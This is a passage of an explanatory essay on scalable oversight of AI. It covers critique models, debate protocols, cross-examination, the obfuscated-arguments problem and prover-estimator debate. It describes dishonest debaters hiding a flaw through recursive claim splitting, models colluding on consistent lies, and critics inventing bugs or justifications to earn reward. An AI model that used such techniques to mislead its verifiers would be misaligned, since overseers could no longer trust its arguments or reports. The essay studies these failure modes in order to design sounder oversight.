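These results somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on. In real use, nobody knows in advance which solutions are valid. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions, with a limit of 5% on valid solutions rejected by mistake. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because no threshold was strict enough to meet the limit. The test sets are also small. With 35 valid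 solutions, a 5% limit allows only one mistaken rejection.

Nie and colleagues also measured directly whether a specific error is easier to judge than a whole solution. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for alleged errors. The comparison isn't quite even, because people labeled the solutions as valid or invalid, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the alleged errors as substantial or not. If models tend to make the same mistakes, GPT-6 Astra's labels could make the validator look better than it is.

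Outside the benchmarks, the researchers ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 of OpenAI's mathematical preprints. In each one, it found a mistake that human experts confirmed. The main conclusion of each paper still held after corrections. A protocol that rejects any answer with a confirmed error would have rejected all 11, even though a mathematician would rather have them repaired.

### Early tests of critiques for human reviewers

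OpenAI had already used much weaker models to study whether written critiques help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers who saw eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

Some of the extra faults could have been imaginary. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques to be valid and 71% of the aided ones. So the help increased the number of valid critiques without noticeably lowering their quality, but reviewers who had it still missed more than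 half of the deliberate flaws.

Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. They also found that models don't always point out the flaws they can detect. On the summaries, a model picked the better of two answers more reliably by rating them than by writing critiques that convinced a person. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between rating and critiquing didn't clearly shrink. This is a problem for any protocol that relies on witnesses, because a critic that detects a bad answer without identifying a flaw gives the verifier nothing to check.

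Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. They then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, using people's ratings of its critiques. Because the raters knew what the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Without a known bug, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

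CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, even though the programmers spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. When the code contained ChatGPT's own bugs instead, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

In one example, a program should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether each file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that somebody could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer can confirm this at once, since the path "/safedir2/passwords" also starts with "/safedir". But in the same review, CriticGPT exaggerated the seriousness of other problems. In a different review, of a short encryption program, it reported at least one bug that did not exist.

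Such invented bugs were common. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. They added a search method that lets users trade off catching real bugs against avoiding invented ones by adjusting the length of the critique, but they did not know which balance was best for training. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer problems, mostly because they deleted some of its comments, doing the verifier's job of rejecting false objections.

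The critic also found faults in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

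On harder problems, an early version of CriticGPT did not help programmers significantly. They saw a right and a wrong solution to a difficult competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, because they had sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution. They also had not studied bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to show in a short excerpt.

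### Training critics not to invent errors

Later training methods check the critiques themselves. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded this critic for matching experts' scores. They noticed that it could then earn the full reward for a faulty proof by giving the right score and inventing the reasons. A critic that did this would be useless to a person who has to confirm a specific error.

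Their solution was to have another model review the critiques. Experts first rated a set of critiques according to whether the alleged errors existed and justified the score. The second model learned to predict these ratings. The critic's reward then became a product:

reward = format × score accuracy × critique quality.

Because the terms are multiplied, a critic that gives the right score but invents all its errors now gets no reward. The average quality of the critic's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The second model measured this improvement itself, so the critic may partly have learned to write critiques which that model rates highly. Still, the result shows that the score alone is weak evidence that a critic's reasons are real.

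Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The critic examines each proof many times, and the second model reviews every critique that reports an error. If the second model confirms enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported error, the proof counts as fully correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling, and its labels agreed well with those of experts in spot checks.

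The final model completely solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition and scored 118 out of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Experts checked the proofs, and those that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. Surviving criticism was therefore a good sign of correctness for these competition problems. But during training, the automatic labels count a proof as correct if it survives criticism, so if the critic regularly misses some kind of error, the model that writes the proofs can get full marks for proofs that contain it.

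## Letting an opponent choose the claim to check

A critic's objection can also be wrong, so the prover needs a chance to answer it. Suppose the critic objects that a $21,000 payment in the audit report has no receipt. The prover replies that the receipt is on page 240, and the critic answers that this receipt names a different supplier. The treasurer can now settle the dispute by checking the supplier's name on page 240. Debate uses exchanges like this to narrow a large dispute to one small claim that decides it.

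### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues proposed the following game in 2018:

1. Two models see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model told her the most useful true things.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

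In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One model says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first model loses if it has no answer to this or if it switches to Hawaii, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

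The arguments the two models could make form a huge tree, with a branch for every possible reply. The verifier sees one path through it and judges the claim at the end. She never sees the other branches, such as those about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The path is good evidence only if both models are strong players who chose their best reply at every turn. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go players is better by watching a game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

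A verifier can sometimes check the final claim without knowing all the words in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof that is thousands of pages long, in which the critic says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. After some argument, the only remaining dispute is whether "the free functor" is unique. Both models agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A verifier who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows. The critic can't win by rejecting one of the earlier statements, because it has already said where the first mistake is.

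### Why a weak verifier can settle hard problems

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, the algorithm can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

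Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> whole numbers below 2<sup>100</sup>. The verifier can quickly test whether any one of them is prime, but she could never test them all. So the prover states how many primes there are in the whole range, in its lower half and in its upper half. The verifier checks that the counts for the two halves add up to the total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and the opponent says which. The prover then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds, each requiring one addition, only one number is left, and the verifier tests whether it is prime.

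The same method works for any computation with a small memory, even one that takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The prover writes down the contents of the memory at the halfway point, and the opponent picks the half with the mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step. The theory behind this predates AI debate, and Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

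However, the opponent needs the number of primes in each half to pick the right one, and no real model can count them all. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect anyone to train models that solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Recognizing a digit from six pixels

"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The verifier was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few lit pixels chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole image then debated, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a lit pixel, which they could choose but not fake, and the network decided between the two digits.

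The table shows how often the network was right with random pixels, and how often the honest program won the debate.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its digit | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement with four pixels came from making the liar commit to one digit in advance. The improvement in the last column doesn't come from giving the network fewer digits to choose from, because the honest program got credit for an image there only if it could beat all nine possible lies.

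The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. For example, the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of the rules, which let debaters show only lit pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have refuted an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

The researchers decided in advance which program would be honest. Before every move, each program searched through thousands of continuations, with full access to the network it had to convince. Neither was trained to debate. The experiment therefore shows that honesty had an advantage in this game, but it doesn't test whether training would produce an honest debater.

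### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that real models might be able to follow. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to work out the answer, and it can win even against a liar with unlimited power. The verifier needs far less. In the simplest protocol:

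1. The prover writes out the whole computation, step by step.
2. The opponent points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step and ignores the rest.

Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers, and others require judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks for a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the model to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and people have to decide what counts as one. While writing the review, the prover predicts what a person would say about each study, and the opponent checks these predictions against its own. Only the verifier consults the human-judgment oracle, which means asking an actual person, and she asks at most one question. A person therefore makes at most one judgment, even if the review involves 5,000.

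This works only if the prover can write the computation as steps that a person could judge. That version may exist but be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay to the paper, describes a model that has learned a shortcut from its training data. Justifying the answer in a way people can follow might take as many steps as there are words in that data. Splitting the shortcut into smaller and smaller questions doesn't reliably help, because the result can be an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find.

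### Finding one wrong entry among 1,024

Suppose the charity's ledger has 1,024 entries, and the prover has to calculate the closing balance by adding or subtracting one entry at each step. Both debaters accept the opening balance of $80,000. The prover says the closing balance is $12,600, and the opponent says it is $11,700. The treasurer doesn't have time to add up the ledger.

The debaters can use a second protocol from the same paper, which works by halving. The prover states the balance after entry 512. If the opponent disputes this figure, the mistake must be in the first half. If it accepts the figure, the mistake must be in the second half, since the debaters now agree on the balance at the start of that half and disagree about the end. They repeat this until one entry is left. Suppose the prover's only mistake is at entry 700:

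| Round | Prover gives the balance after entry | Opponent's response | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | disputes | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | disputes | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | accepts | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | disputes | 697 to 700 |
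| 9 | 698 | accepts | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | accepts | 700 |

Ten rounds are enough because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Both debaters accept a balance of $41,250 after entry 699, and the prover claims it is $40,800 after entry 700. The treasurer looks up entry 700 in the ledger and finds a payment of $1,350. The balance should be $39,900, so she rejects the prover's answer.

She has seen 12 balances (the opening one, the closing one and the ten that the prover gave along the way), the opponent's ten responses and one ledger entry. She never reads the other 1,023 entries or 1,013 balances. But she needs access to the real ledger, because a prover that could show her a forged version of entry 700 would win.

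The prover can't avoid being caught by lying earlier. If it gives a false balance after entry 512, the opponent disputes that figure and the debate moves to the first half. Any stretch that starts with a correct balance and ends with a false one must contain a wrong step. If the prover's calculation is right and the opponent is lying, every balance is correct, so the last step will pass the treasurer's check whichever halves the opponent picks.

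The guarantee against a false answer assumes that one side argues for the truth and is able to do so. The prover may be much more powerful than the opponent, but the opponent must be able to redo the calculation, which here means adding up the ledger. If the opponent wrongly disputes the balance after entry 512, the debate moves to a half with no mistake in it, and the false closing balance stands. An opponent that picks the right half 95% of the time, with independent errors, is right in all ten rounds only about 60% of the time.

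If the prover writes out all 1,024 balances at the start, the opponent can go straight to entry 700. The treasurer then needs only that entry and the balances on either side of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little a verifier has to read in such a debate. For a computation made of 1,024 logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one, the verifier reads 13 bits: ten to learn which gate the opponent means, two for the gate's inputs and one for its claimed output. For about a million gates, she reads 23. They also proved that for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But the count doesn't measure how hard a step is to understand, which may matter more to a person than the step's length.

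### Questioning a copy of the debater

The treasurer could follow the halving because the state of the calculation was always a single number. If each step instead updated the charity's complete accounts, she could not read even one intermediate state. The prover would have to summarize the states, and a summary can be ambiguous.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how this happened when people at OpenAI debated physics questions in 2019. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two ways. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not, and only an increase in the total would make the tub overflow. Whichever part of the argument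 the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one switched to the meaning that made that part true.

The researchers' solution was cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement, asking, for example, "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it can't adapt its answer. If it picks one meaning, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the contradiction to the verifier. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate this, for example with teams of two in which one member leaves the room. With a language model, deleting the later messages and asking again is enough.

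In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it in the protocol where the prover writes out every step, because it lets the verifier check one step without reading everything the computation holds in memory.

### When people disagree about a step

The human-judgment oracle described so far always gives the same answer to the same question. Real people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which the oracle returns yes with a certain probability.

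In the caffeine review, the prover now states how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in a study, say 75%. It then leaves the study out with that probability and moves on. To stop either debater from rigging the draw, a copy of each one supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The draw uses only the part of their sum after the decimal point, which makes it fair as long as one debater is honest. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and object to the stated probability. The verifier then puts that one question to many people and compares the share who say yes with the prover's figure.

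A dishonest prover could try to shade every probability by an amount too small for anyone to detect. Over thousands of steps, this could change the result. The guarantee therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how much such changes can add up. If M is the computation, O the real oracle and O′ any other oracle, then for every question x,

|P(M answers yes to x using O) − P(M answers yes to x using O′)| < K × d(O, O′),

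where d(O, O′) is the largest difference between the two oracles' chances of saying yes to any single query. Suppose the prover shifts every probability by up to 0.1 percentage points. If K is 2, the chance of a final yes changes by less than 0.2 points. If K is 1,000, it could change by almost 100 points, and the protocol would be of little use.

The resources needed by the three versions grow as follows, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of steps, S is the memory the computation uses, and l is the length of a question to a person.

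| | Halving | Full computation written out | Uncertain judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for an honest debater | T log T | T log T | K<sup>2</sup>T log T |
| Work for the verifier | S log T | l log T | K<sup>2</sup> + l log T |
| Human judgments | constant | constant | K<sup>2</sup> |

For uncertain judgments, the constants are too large to ignore. In the published protocol, the verifier collects 192d<sup>2</sup> ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. Even if K is only 1, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. A tighter proof could lower the number, but the verifier must detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point, which would still take a very large sample. The guarantee is also modest, since the verifier accepts a true answer at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would reduce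 the chance of a mistake to about 2%, but would take 101 times as much work.

### Where a truthful opponent comes from

If both models had said that the closing balance was $12,600, there would have been no dispute, and the treasurer would never have looked at entry 700. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic. They worry most about the need for a truthful model, and they develop protocols with a single prover instead.

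Supporters of debate reply that the zero-sum reward is meant to make the opponent truthful. A model that goes along with the false balance misses a win it could have had by disputing the balance and leading the treasurer to entry 700. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the side with the correct answer always has a strategy that wins more than half the time, whatever the other side does. The game also doesn't force either model to lie, because in the original version both may give the same answer.

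Barnes and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify telling the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest. The assumption may be false, but if a judge who makes it prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy. This is true however she judges debates in which both debaters lie, although the researchers were unsure how those judgments would affect training.

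Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both models when both are honest, because the judge has no independent way to recognize honesty. The models could therefore earn the reward by agreeing on consistent lies.

The zero-sum argument applies to models that play perfectly, which training may not produce. Irving and colleagues described how training could go wrong. Both models might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, because there are none to expose. One of them could then start lying and win for a while. This would be especially harmful after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run debates without people and trust the prover's output unless the opponent objects.

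*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can fail even in a tiny game. The prover chooses one of two answers to a question and supports it with one of two arguments. The judge reaches the truth if the prover uses the good argument, but believes whatever the opponent says if the prover uses the bad one. The prover doesn't know which argument is good, so it starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only when it loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the opponent then agrees with the wrong answer, the prover wins and so keeps giving that answer in every round.

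An opponent that agrees loses the round, but under the researchers' assumptions it has no incentive to object. They assumed that each debater minimizes its worst-case losses, and in the worst case this opponent loses every round whatever it does. When they counted only the losses the opponent could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers fell to at most 1.5, however long training lasted. Ordinary training rewards a model for the rounds it actually plays, so the opponent would probably learn to object there too.

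Lechner and colleagues give a stronger example, in which opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with the better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that training models to cooperate deserves more attention. However, they assume that cooperating debaters want to find the right answer. Someone who can't tell which answers are right has no direct way to reward models for wanting this, and a shared reward for convincing the judge would bring back the danger of collusion.

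On the whole, Chen and colleagues' objection is stronger against debate in practice than against the theory. The theorems hold even if the model isn't honest by nature. However, they require an opponent that has learned to expose false answers, and they don't guarantee that training will produce one.

Equal ability is easier to arrange, since the same model can play both sides. Irving and colleagues recommended this because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But if the model misreads entry 700 as a payment of $450, both copies will arrive at $12,600, and neither will have a reason to object.

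## When a false argument hides its flaw

In the ledger debate, the opponent could find the wrong entry because it could add up the ledger itself. But a critic may know that a conclusion is false without being able to tell which step is wrong, which leaves it with nothing specific to show the verifier. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running into it in debates between people.

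### What happened in the physics debates

The debaters argued about physics questions like the one about the iceberg. The researchers hired judges online, accepting only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The researchers kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found new ways to win. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made both sides list their claims, and the debate then continued with one claim and one objection to it. Others drew a misleading conclusion from true claims, so the rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Cross-examination dealt with words whose meaning shifted during a debate.

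The scoring also had to be fixed, because simply giving the win to the debater whose estimate was closer to the outcome rewards dishonesty. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The statement turns out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater wins. The researchers therefore used a score that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so that the honest debater does better on average.

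Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for every physics question they had studied. In the examples they published, nobody could tell at the early forks which half of the argument contained the mistake, and no method of finding it seemed easier than checking every claim. This evidence is informal, because they gave examples but no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

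### A false argument that is easy to make and hard to refute

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. This is possible because some tests for primes don't involve finding factors. For example, if n is a prime other than 2, dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so we know 91 is not prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13.

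Suppose a prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into 1,024 intervals and claims that each contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two different primes, so exactly one of these 1,024 claims is false. The critic knows this but can't tell which one without making real progress on factoring the number. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and the prover can then split the chosen interval again. The prover can make this argument without knowing where the factor is either.

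This trick might not work on a careful verifier. The critic could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so the failure to find a factor shouldn't persuade anyone. But Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. The prover picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should help support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The prover then defends the subclaim in the same way.

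The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion. The prover picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

To argue for a false statement F, the prover can pick an uncertain statement A and claim "A" and "if A, then F." Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. The first is false if A is false; otherwise the second is. A critic who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. To defend A, the prover picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true." If A is false, exactly one of these is false, depending on B. After ten rounds of splitting every claim this way, the argument has 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

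### Why the verifier can't reject every suspicious argument

Suppose the charity's audit report rests on 1,024 invoices. From thousands of earlier audits, the critic has learned to recognize a spending pattern that almost always means somebody forged an invoice. It correctly concludes that this report relies on a forged invoice, but it can't identify which one. If the treasurer picks an invoice at random and calls the supplier, there is a 99.9% chance that the invoice is genuine.

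The next year, all 1,024 invoices are genuine, and a dishonest critic says it sees the same pattern. The treasurer checks an invoice and finds nothing wrong. She has almost exactly the same evidence as the year before. If she initially thought a report had a 50% chance of containing one forgery, a single genuine invoice should lower her estimate to 49.98%. She would have to check 973 invoices to have a 95% chance of finding a single forgery.

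If she rejects a report whenever the critic claims to suspect a flaw, a dishonest critic can get every long report rejected, and the protocol loses completeness. If she accepts a report unless the critic names the forged invoice, the prover can get a false report accepted, and the protocol loses soundness.

An honest prover can't always avoid the problem by keeping its argument short, because a layperson can't follow an expert's shortcuts, as Barnes and Christiano point out. They mapped out two honest physics arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and the researchers thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

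*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored whether the critic could expose a prover that claims knowledge it doesn't have. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two large primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the prover which intervals contain a factor. If the copy answers that none do, the critic reveals the primes. But this requires a problem to which the critic secretly knows the answer, and for some kinds of problems it can't make one. For example, it can be hard to find any input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a given output. The copy could also answer that it doesn't know, and then somebody would have to show that the new problem was about as hard as the original.

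Barnes and Christiano concluded that a verifier may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the conclusion was false. Such an argument is either short enough to search or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false.

### Making the prover bet against an estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the critic of having to find the flaw. Their critic is an estimator, which only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to find a mistake in the estimates. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a revision in July 2026 corrected. The protocol works like this:

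1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward that is larger the more the estimate agrees with its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimate is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. These can depend on one another, as in "if the first nine are true, the tenth is false."
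4. The aggregation rule turns the new estimates into a probability for the claim. If this differs from the old estimate in the direction the prover bet on, the prover wins the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim and higher stakes.
6. At the end, a person judges the last claim, and her verdict settles the final bet.

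Whatever the prover wins, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all hold. One is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator rates the main claim as false and exactly one subclaim as false, and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover can't win anything by betting on the main claim. It picks a subclaim for the person to judge and bets that 90% is too low. The prover wins 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it wins 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Betting that 90% is too high also wins nothing on average.

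Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare judging an argument with a hidden flaw to reviewing a program written as one giant function. Both the reviewer and the program's author can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are. The reviewer can give low probabilities to the author's claims, and the author has no reliable way to show that any particular probability is too low.

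### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator again says the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Its estimates are still consistent. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim, but the prover can win only 0.1 by betting on a subclaim. If that subclaim depends on ten others, the estimator can reduce its error to 0.01 in the next round.

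To make up for this, the stakes rise in every round. If the estimator can shrink its error at most tenfold per round, raising the stakes tenfold each round keeps an honest prover from losing out. The protocol therefore needs a limit on how far small errors in the subclaims can add up. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities lead to an error of at most ρε in the main claim's probability. In this example, ρ is 10.

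Suppose there are d levels of splitting, every split is ρ-stable, and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up. Then an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, no matter how powerful the estimator is. For any prover at all, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to

a/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where a is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover that is wrong about a fifth of the questions earns at most 0.8/256 plus the margin. This second guarantee holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable, so instability costs the protocol completeness but not soundness.

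The theorem holds only on average over many questions, not for each report that the treasurer might review. It also requires the estimator to know what the prover knows. A prover that knew which of the ten subclaims was false could bet that 90% was too high for that one and win 0.9. Irving says in the comments on his and Brown-Cohen's summary that the estimator and the prover should be the same model or similar ones.

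The theorem also doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns every possibility the same probability. If the prover could tell the estimates from the truth in any way, the proof corrects them, and it repeats this until the prover can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that few corrections are needed, but each one requires knowing the truth, so nobody could run the procedure. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so that number has to be small.

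Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator using small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models debated questions about long passages of text, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and none of the three sizes improved stably. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimates were close to 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. They may be right, but a prover that can't write relevant subclaims doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. They also didn't build arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol can handle obfuscation.

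Barnes raised a more basic objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, writing that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a verifier can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same. Prover-estimator debate accepts such arguments only when they are stable.

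### Measuring how easily errors overturn a conclusion

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. It requires no estimates from the critic, and its guarantee applies to each question separately:

1. The prover answers the question, splits its claim into subclaims, and says whether each is true or false. If the aggregation rule doesn't turn these values into the prover's answer, the prover loses.
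2. The critic calculates how sensitive the split is to errors. If the result is above an agreed limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. The prover must now defend what it said about this subclaim, so the process starts again from step 1.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the claim that is left.

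The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Let f be the aggregation rule and z the list of truth values that the prover gave. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing all of its values, from true to false or the reverse, changes the verdict on the main claim. Give each subclaim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the smallest possible total weight:

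fbs<sub>z</sub>(f) = min Σ t<sub>i</sub>, where Σ<sub>i in B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The critic draws each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's answer is false, the subclaims the prover lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would change the verdict. The weights in this block add up to at least 1. If the weights of all subclaims add up to ρ, the critic picks one of the lies with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which subclaims are false.

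The fractional block sensitivity ρ can also be defined from the liar's side. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more, and the blocks containing any one subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total weight of all the blocks is ρ. If a liar chooses a block at random in proportion to weights that reach this maximum, and lies about everything in it, each subclaim is a lie with probability at most 1/ρ. Checking a single subclaim therefore catches the liar with probability at most 1/ρ, however that subclaim is chosen.

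Li and colleagues apply this to the statistical assumption, which is justified when a majority of the papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the prover claims that 66 of them, or two thirds, qualify. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers qualify, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false claim. The weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 papers and zero for the rest, which gives a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 4.

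If the prover says that exactly 50 papers qualify, one false claim is enough to change the verdict. A random check finds it only one time in 50, and the critic may have to check all 50 to be sure. The same calculation works for other majorities:

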